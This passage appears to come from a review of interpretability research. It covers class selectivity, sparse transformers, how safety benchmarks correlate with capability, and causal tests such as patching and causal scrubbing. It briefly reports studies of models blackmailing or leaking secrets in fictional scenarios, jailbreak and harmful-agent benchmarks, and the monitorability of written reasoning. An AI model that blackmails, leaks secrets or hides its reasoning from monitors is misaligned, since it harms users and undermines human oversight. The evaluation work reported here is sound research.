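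Some neurons in an image classifier respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. They are easy to describe, so researchers have often used this selectivity to decide what a neuron does. A common index compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on the other classes:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

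A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on other images scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

If classifiers relied on selective neurons, training those neurons to be less selective should make the classifiers worse. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In ResNet18, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In ResNet20, trained on the simpler CIFAR10 images, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy significantly in every model and dataset they tried.

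The extra training term probably didn't lower accuracy only by competing with the main objective, as any added term might. A term that pushed selectivity in the opposite direction reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it.

These results count against claim 5, at least for this measure of interpretability. They don't show that the networks stopped representing classes, because a network can spread the same information over many neurons, none of them selective alone, and still combine them in its last layer. As with Şahin and colleagues' model, the results concern what a network can learn, and an ordinary network may still rely on its selective neurons.

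### Weight-sparse transformers: holding capability fixed

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares models that are about equally capable. The researchers trained sparse transformers, in which most weights are forced to zero so that each neuron has few connections. For several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task in a sparse model and in an ordinary dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average.

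A smaller circuit is easier for a person to understand, so interpretability changed a great deal while capability stayed about the same. That is hard to reconcile with any strong version of claim 5. The circuits could also do the tasks with the rest of the network ablated, and ablating only their nodes severely impaired performance. This supports claim 1 for those nodes. Because the circuits are small enough to read, these ablations also give researchers a better starting point for claim 4 than an ordinary ablation does.

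Part of the reduction may follow from how circuit size is defined. If size counts connections, forcing weights to zero removes connections from every possible circuit, including bad ones. Readers benefit just as much either way, but the ratio of 16 would then only partly reflect how the models organise their computation.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain models one weight at a time, which raises a similar issue. A weight of zero is trivial to explain, so counting zeros would automatically raise the score of any sparse model. The more useful finding is that many of the nonzero weights can also be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also notes that a weight may contribute differently to different circuits, so an explanation that holds on one kind of text may not hold on another.

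Comparing sparse and dense models at the same loss hides the capability lost to sparsity. Any sparse model is a special case of a dense model of the same shape, so the best dense model can always fit the training text at least as well. To reach the same loss, a sparse model will generally need to be larger or train for longer. Among models of the same size, we should therefore expect more sparsity to make circuits easier to understand and capability lower, which is the reverse of claim 5. Making the models larger can recover some of the lost capability, but it also gives researchers more to explain.

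The models people use are dense, and a readable circuit in a sparse model may not match how a dense model does the same task. The 2025 paper addresses this with "bridges", which are linear maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can switch from one model to the other partway through and still predict text well. If this works, researchers can use the sparse model to study the dense one.

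### Which links survived?

| What researchers did | What happened to the other score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | The in-context learning score fell; few-shot accuracy fell about as much as with random heads in ordinary models above a billion parameters | Claim 1 for the first capability, with little support for the second |
| Trained a model with little incentive to copy | Abstractive accuracy stayed close to normal | A model can acquire this ability with few induction heads |
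| Deleted part of speech from BERT | Word prediction fell well beyond the random control | Claim 3 |
| Deleted phrase boundaries from BERT | Word prediction hardly changed | Against claim 3 at that point in the network |
| Trained class selectivity down or up | Accuracy mostly held or rose when selectivity went down, and fell when it went up | Against claim 5 |
| Made weights sparse at similar loss | Circuits became about 16 times smaller | Against claim 5; claim 1 for the circuit's nodes |

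In both cases where the link survived, the capability metric depends heavily on the specific function that the interpretability metric detects. Prefix matching finds heads that locate earlier copies of a sequence, and the in-context learning score mostly measures how well a model predicts repeated text. Similarly, part of speech largely determines words such as "and". The link weakened when researchers moved from copying to few-shot learning in general, even though both are called in-context learning.

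These experiments support claim 5 least. Leavitt and Morcos changed interpretability a lot with little loss of capability, and the sparse transformers differed greatly in interpretability at similar capability. Either result would be surprising if interpretability and capability generally rose and fell together.

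## What do correlations between safety and capability scores across models show?

Claim 5, that interpretability and capability generally go together, is about many models, so an obvious test is to score many models on both and calculate the correlation. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with safety scores in place of interpretability scores. The inference is the same, so those studies are a good guide to how strong a conclusion such a correlation can support.

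In a correlation across models, each data point is a separate model, and nobody has intervened on anything. Suppose one model beats another on both a science exam and a test of truthfulness. It may also be larger and a year newer, and come from a developer that does more safety training. Any of these could explain either result. Ablating a head, by contrast, lets a researcher compare two versions of one model that differ only in that head, so the ablation must have caused any difference in the scores.

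Overall capability could explain a correlation across models, just as it could explain a joint drop within one model. Models also aren't independent data points, because those from one developer often share training data and methods. Twenty models from five developers therefore provide less evidence than twenty unrelated models would.

### How to give each model one capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced the method that later studies build on or argue with. Their worry was that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. This is possible with any safety benchmark (a set of test items with a scoring rule) on which models improve simply by becoming more capable. To find out which benchmarks these are, they did the following:

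1. They collected the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They found the first principal component, which is the set of weights $w$ (with squares summing to 1) that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. Each model's total is its capability score:

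$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's method correlates the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. It gives 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

The first component captured 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. These percentages mostly reflect the correlations between the benchmarks, so they don't show that a single ability underlies the scores. The average correlation between capability benchmarks for chat models was 0.675. If all 12 had correlated with each other at exactly that level, the first component would have captured $(1 + 11 \times 0.675)/12$,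 or 70%, of the variance, whatever the reason for the correlations.

One likely reason is scale. Among base models, the capability score had a correlation of 0.965 with the amount of computation used in training.

### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. They write correlations as percentages, so the 0.787 for MT-Bench below appears in their paper as 78.7%.

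| Benchmark | What earns a model a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that match human preferences, as rated by another model | 0.787 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.285 |
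| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to trick it | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing less harm in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biology) | Getting questions about dangerous biology wrong | −0.875 |

They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With only 26 models, it is hard to tell whether a correlation near that threshold is above or below it. A correlation of exactly 0.40 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.7, even if the models were independent. For MT-Bench, the interval would be about 0.57 to 0.90. The results near the top and bottom of the table are therefore fairly secure, but those in the middle could easily change with a different set of models.

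The result for WMDP arises because a model that knows no biology has no dangerous knowledge to reveal and so gets a high score. The benchmark is useful for checking whether researchers have removed such knowledge from a capable model, but it is a poor way to compare how carefully different models behave.

Calibration is the clearest example of a safety score that turns out to measure capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. If $q$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $p_q$ is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

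$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_q - q)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_q(1 - p_q)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a term that depends on accuracy. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. When they used only the square root of the calibration error term, the correlation was 0.201. This is another case of metric coupling, like the faithfulness scores that depend on the same answers as accuracy.

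### What high and low correlations mean

Ren and colleagues say that a high correlation means a benchmark probably measures capability and not a separate safety property. This is clearly right for the Brier score and plausible for BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say which is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it misread the passage.

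Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). But the correlation with capability depends on which BBQ items are scored. Ren and colleagues found that it was 0.768 on items where the passage contains the answer and −0.373 on ambiguous items.

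The other possible explanation for a high correlation is that capability helps produce safety. A model that knows more medicine is less likely to give dangerous advice by mistake, so a good test of medical safety should correlate with capability, and that correlation would be no reason to distrust the test.

Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can capture a safety property and still rise with capability. They argue that such a property will probably improve as developers build more capable models, so safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. That advice about priorities is reasonable whether the benchmark measures safety well or badly. But it's a much weaker conclusion than saying the benchmark doesn't measure safety, and we can't tell from the correlation alone whether it does. Ren and colleagues also point out that more capable models can do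 more damage if misused, so better scores may not mean less risk overall.

A low correlation doesn't validate a benchmark either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random wouldn't correlate with capability. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings often agreed only weakly between safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal. They don't conclude from this that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't rise and fall together.

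*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validating safety benchmarks against each other ill-posed, because they target different kinds of harm. That may be true, but a benchmark then needs some other evidence that it measures what its name suggests.

### Adjusting for capability

Researchers often try to remove the common factor by calculating a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores after subtracting what capability predicts about each of them. If $x$ and $y$ are the two scores and $z$ is capability, then

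$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a safety score and an interpretability score have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.7^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.51} \approx 0.02$$

so nearly all of the apparent relationship is what we'd expect from two scores that both follow capability.

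The partial correlation formula removes only the capability that the researcher has measured. If true capability has a correlation of 0.7 with each score and fully explains the link between them, the two scores have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. A capability test that has a correlation of only 0.8 with true capability will have a correlation of 0.56 with each score, and controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of 0.26. This remaining correlation comes from the capability that the test missed, but it could be mistaken for a link unrelated to capability.

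#### Removing a real effect

Adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose better training data makes models more capable, and more capable models are more truthful. The correlations could be the same as before: 0.7 between data quality and capability, 0.7 between capability and truthfulness, and 0.5 between data quality and truthfulness. Adjusting for capability again reduces the last correlation to 0.02, even though better data leads to more truthful models in this case.

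In this example, better data makes models more truthful by making them more capable. Capability is now a mediator, so holding it fixed removes this indirect effect and leaves almost no connection between data quality and truthfulness. The numbers would be the same if capability were a common cause of both scores, so the researcher can't use them to decide whether to adjust for capability.

Adjustment can create a correlation that wasn't there. Suppose the quality of a model's training data is unrelated to the amount of computation used in training, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with capability. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between data quality and computation is −0.56. Among equally capable models, those with worse data tend to have had more computation, which made up for the worse data.

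*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 leading models in 10 languages, giving 100 combinations. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks on the model and +0.84 with a score for cultural sensitivity. Subtracting the average for each model and for each language weakened these correlations to −0.03 and +0.23.

The adjusted figures show only whether a model is safer in the languages where it is unusually capable. Models don't seem to resist attacks better in those languages. But if some models resist attacks better because they are more capable in every language, subtracting each model's average would also remove that effect.

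### Results that change with the models

Even a carefully adjusted correlation describes only the models in the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran up to 22 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four benchmarks. Two of these matter most here:

- In R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe.
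- In AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent and receives harmful tasks with several steps. It scores higher for safety if it completes less of them.

Across seven models, those that did less harm in AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge (correlation −0.64), which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Small samples produce such patterns easily. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The +0.02 figure isn't stable either. Leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

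They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and compared this with a capability score based on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among 21 models, the correlation was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. After they added newer models and a few more developers, the correlation was −0.16 among all 40 models and +0.07 among the 19 new ones alone.

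The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so the change doesn't establish that the original relationship was due to chance. The larger sample also contains the original 21 models, so it isn't an independent check. The data don't show whether more capable models behave worse in these scenarios.

A model's developer seems to matter a good deal to its safety scores. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and good behaviour in the scenarios was positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the models' ranks on good behaviour, and more than half on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are rough because there were only a few models from each developer, but they suggest that how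 a developer trains a model can matter more than how capable the model is.

#### A score that rewards a fixed answer

The result also depends on how researchers summarise the same answers. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

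In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is $2 \times 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690$. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although Wang and colleagues found that all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

The F1 score on R-Judge gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record, and this affects its correlation with capability. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.76 with F1, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless. A researcher could report from the same answers that R-Judge mostly tracks capability or that it hardly does, depending on the metric.

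On AgentHarm, an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Incompetent models can therefore look safe, which would lower the correlation between safety and capability.

One correlation remained after adjusting for capability. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on the jailbreak test. Allowing for similarity between models from the same developer, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm captures something about such compliance, but not that it measures safety in general.

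After adjustment, no safety score was detectably related to success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

### One factor or several?

These methods treat capability as a single number. Factor analysis tests whether that is reasonable by estimating how many hidden variables are needed to reproduce the correlations between scores.

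Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to a public leaderboard of recent models. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and one model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks imitated paid work or multi-step tasks, and Zhu asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measured anything distinct.

The standard test supported only one factor. To measure how dominant it was, Zhu extracted three factors anyway, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. The models' release dates explained about half of the variation in that first factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval, from −5.3 to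 +32.7, included zero.

Adjusting for date has the same drawback as adjusting for capability. Newer models really are better, so the adjustment removes some real progress, as Zhu points out.

The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid one of them and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors explained 80.8% of the variance, slightly more than the 77.1% explained by a simple average. The advantage was reliable for the linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed for methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore captures most of the differences in capability between models but may miss some, so adjusting for it could leave some of the effect of capability in the results.

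#### Three factors in safety benchmarks

For safety, one number does much worse. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks in the study behind reports in August 2026 that such benchmarks measure three things. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. In their method, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

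$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates better models from worse ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, are at opposite ends of refusal strictness. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so averaging the two scores would partly cancel out differences in strictness. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

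The third factor is less certain. Some of the statistical criteria selected two factors, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion. The contextual harm factor also rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only two of the eight that were scored by searching the answers for set phrases, so the factor might partly reflect the scoring method.

There is some reason to take that possibility seriously. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a scoring format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (standardised effects of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, shared format predicted higher correlations but shared concept did not.

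All eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study test safety, so the three factors can't show how safety relates to capability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, covered 100 models and 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value, and much more weakly with reasoning. But BBQ correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety, and WMDP correlated at −0.89 with reasoning.

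These results match Ren and colleagues' finding that some safety benchmarks mostly track capability and others don't. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The studies' different mixes probably explain why one found two dimensions and the other found three.

Even a single benchmark can contain several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one factor couldn't account for the results on HarmBench, though the paper couldn't identify the additional dimensions. In Ai2's analysis, HarmBench's items about copyright were much less related to safety than its other items.

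### What this means for claim 5

Most of these studies measure safety rather than interpretability, so they bear on claim 5 only indirectly. They show that the correlations between capability and different scores labeled "safety" can range from about −0.9 to +0.9. Interpretability metrics are at least as varied, so a positive correlation between capability and one of them would be weak evidence about the rest.

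A few studies have directly compared models' capability with measures of their explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict their behaviour. Every model's explanations helped, correcting up to about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations improved steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to improve with size among Gemma 3 models, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. The paper suggests that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of capability.

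*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared saved versions of the same model from different points in its training. This keeps the developer and the architecture constant, which comparisons between models can't do. It measured monitorability, which is how much a model's written reasoning reveals about how it reaches its answers. In one small DeepSeek model, monitorability rose with capability in mathematics, but the two were often negatively correlated in other subjects. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative for mathematics and positive for programming.

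The studies of written reasoning described earlier, by Bentham and colleagues and by Young, also disagreed about the direction.

So claim 5 has little support as a general statement. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that very weak models give poor explanations and improve up to a point. But the models compared differ in many ways, so even this narrower claim doesn't show that making a model easier to interpret would make it more capable, or the reverse. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments on selectivity are better evidence on that question because they changed the interpretability score directly, and accuracy mostly didn't rise and fall with it.

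## Which tests can show that a part carries the mechanism?

To settle claim 4, which is about what one component does, researchers need experiments in which the proposed explanation predicts one result and its rivals predict another. This usually means replacing the component's output with a carefully chosen value instead of deleting it. Ablation can't settle the claim because almost any account of what a component does predicts that performance will fall without it. Comparing many models can't settle it either, because the claim is about a single component.

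### Restoring a value, or a single route

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output replacing the component's own. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that output is enough to change the answer.

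The second run can also be a damaged version of the first, as in the earlier test that restored an induction head's attention weights after an ablation. If restoring a component doesn't bring performance back, that is evidence against the component carrying what the model was missing.

A successful restoration doesn't show that the model needs the component, so Joshi and colleagues support an earlier recommendation to test both restoring a component and breaking it.

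An important weakness of activation patching for claim 4 is that any component that passes the answer along will do well, even if an earlier component worked it out. For example, patching the whole residual stream after the last layer would give a perfect result. Patching can also miss an important component when backup components make up for the change.

Path patching narrows the test to one route between two components. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat it as a nested form of patching, in which the researcher sets a variable to the value it took in an earlier patched run. For the induction circuit, the steps would be:

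1. Run the model on "A B ... A" and on an altered prompt, "C B ... A", and store all the outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the early head's output from the altered prompt. Hold everything else that feeds into the induction head at its original value, and record the induction head's new output.
3. Run the original prompt a third time, changing only the induction head's output to the recorded value.

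In step 2, the change can reach the induction head only directly from the early head. If the circuit is right, the probability of "B" should fall in step 3 by nearly as much as it does when the researcher patches the early head without restrictions. If it hardly falls, the early head mostly affects the answer by some other route. Testing one route at a time can miss routes that compensate for each other.

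### A part can be necessary and still replaceable

Restoring a component's output doesn't show whether something simpler could do the component's job. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* by replacing an AI agent's tool with something simpler. The same logic applies to a component of a network.

The agent answers questions by writing database queries in the language SQL. Its instructions forbid it from looking up the names of tables and columns directly, so it sees them only through a translator tool that turns structured requests into SQL. Removing the translator takes away both the translation and the names. Khoeurn and colleagues therefore built a lookup tool that returns the names but translates nothing, and compared success rates:

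| Model and database | With the translator | Translator removed | Lookup tool instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 9.6% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 58.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with meaningless names | 79.0% | 22.2% | 87.4% |

In the first row, removing the translator nearly destroys the agent's performance, so a researcher might conclude that the agent succeeds because of the translation. The lookup tool shows that this is wrong. If $A$ is the success rate with the translator, $C$ the rate without it and $S$ the rate with the substitute, then

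$$A - C = (A - S) + (S - C).$$

The translation itself contributed −12.9 percentage points (the first term), and seeing the names contributed about +48 (the second). Khoeurn and colleagues call this pattern "necessary, not unique". The lookup tool beat the translator in all eight combinations of model and database, and the difference was significant in six.

The second row shows the opposite danger, that a small net change can hide large effects. Removing the translator from Gemini lowered the score by only 6.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The drop was small because a harmful effect of 18.3 points offset most of the translator's helpful effect of 24.9 points.

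This comparison depends on the substitute providing the same information as the original. Khoeurn and colleagues checked this by counting the database columns the agent had seen before its final query. With Gemini on SQLite, it had seen 19.7 on average in both conditions. The finding that translation did harm applies only to this translator, which failed to process about one in seven of the measures defined for the BigQuery databases, and a better translator might have helped.

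Substitution also works inside a network. In the experiment on abstract patterns in Gemma-2-2B, inserting a function vector fully made up for ablating the symbolic induction heads on the ABB pattern. But it is hard to know what information a head supplies, because a vector of activations has no list of columns to count.

### Resampling what the explanation calls irrelevant

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher draws the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The diagram implies which activations the researcher can swap without harming performance.

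In one example, a model receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two checks, and component C is irrelevant. If the current input is (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can replace C's output with its output on any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, choosing the other inputs at random and working backwards from the model's output.

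If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. An appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, measures this with the loss-recovered ratio used for sparse autoencoders, but its baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers between prompts. A score well below 100% counts against the explanation.

Redwood Research applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, on text where induction was likely to help. The first hypothesis, which was close to the standard account of the induction circuit, recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding details, such as letting the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and separately treating three early heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

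Here, claim 1 (the component affects performance) was much easier to establish than claim 4. Olsson and colleagues had shown by ablation that induction heads matter a great deal in models like this one, but that result didn't show how much the standard description of these heads left out.

A low score can also understate how much a hypothesis explains. Scrubbing combines activations from many inputs, up to 51 in another of Redwood's experiments. Resampled values can disrupt later layers, so the resampling itself may cause some of the missing 65%.

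A high causal scrubbing score can overstate how well an explanation accounts for a model's performance. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. An explanation can also omit components that work against a mechanism, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Scrubbing may then disable those components, so the explanation seems to account for more of the performance than it does. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to the explanation to expose such omissions.

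Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to stop working on the subject. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and thinks researchers should judge their methods by how useful they are for other tasks. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that explanations of small models doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Some explanations have therefore passed the test, but so far they are mostly of small models.

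### Swapping a value in an addition problem

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should preserve performance. An interchange intervention can also use a swap that should change the answer, and the hypothesis has to predict the new answer exactly. Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a theory in which a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a more complicated system, such as a network, only if both respond in the same way to matching interventions.

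Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to that partial sum. The researcher suspects that a hidden unit, L3, holds the partial sum.

1. On the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm has a partial sum of 4 and gives the answer 9.
2. On [4, 5, 6], it has a partial sum of 9 and gives the answer 15.
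3. The researcher runs the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] again, but replaces the partial sum with 9. The answer should now be 9 + 5 = 14.
4. The researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3's activation copied from the run on [4, 5, 6].

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, and any other output counts against it. Suppose L3's activation simply equals the number it holds. We can then compare the swap with an ordinary zero ablation on [1, 3, 5]:

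| What L3 holds | Output after the swap | Output after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 5 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 1 |
| First number only | 12 | 8 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 0 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

The ablation makes the answer wrong in each of the first four cases, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy couldn't tell which of them was true. The swap distinguishes the hypothesis from the four alternatives.

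But one swap isn't always enough. If the output were 12, L3 could hold either the sum of the last two numbers or only the first number. The researcher could tell these apart by copying L3 from [4, 5, 7] instead, which would give 13 in the first case and 12 in the second. It also helps to include swaps that shouldn't change the answer. The input [2, 2, 9] has the same partial sum as [1, 3, 5], so copying L3 from it should leave the answer at 9.

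Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\big[\,\text{network}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = \text{algorithm}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the input the researcher runs, $s$ is the input that supplies the new value, $X$ is the algorithm's variable, and $L$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds $X$. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may use a different algorithm.

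Checking every pair of inputs is often impractical, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. They also have to think of the right algorithm to test, out of a vast number of possible ones.

In real networks, a variable may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations where swapping values between inputs best matches the effect of swapping the variable in the algorithm.

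### How well do current methods work?

Mueller and colleagues compared many of these methods in MIB. Half of the benchmark tests circuits, using a circuit–model distance that is 0 when a circuit behaves exactly like the full model. Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall, a version of EAP-IG, scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on the "Mary and John" task and 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. On the harder ARC science questions, it scored 0.22.

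These circuits reproduce behaviour well, but they may not contain the right connections. To test this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. Guessing would score 0.5, the same version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, and the best method scored 0.81.

Patching every connection exactly, without the approximations that faster methods use, scored only 0.28 on this model, although it had produced the best circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the results are uneven because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating several at once.

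The other half of MIB uses interchange interventions to look for variables. The hypothesis for multiple-choice questions was that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. When Mueller and colleagues swapped the position using DAS, the output matched the prediction in 93–96% of cases at the best layer in each of three models. This is fairly strong evidence for this simple algorithm.

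They found much weaker evidence for the addition method children learn at school. That method carries a 1 in 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, but carries nothing in 30 + 47. If a model has an internal variable for the carried 1, copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

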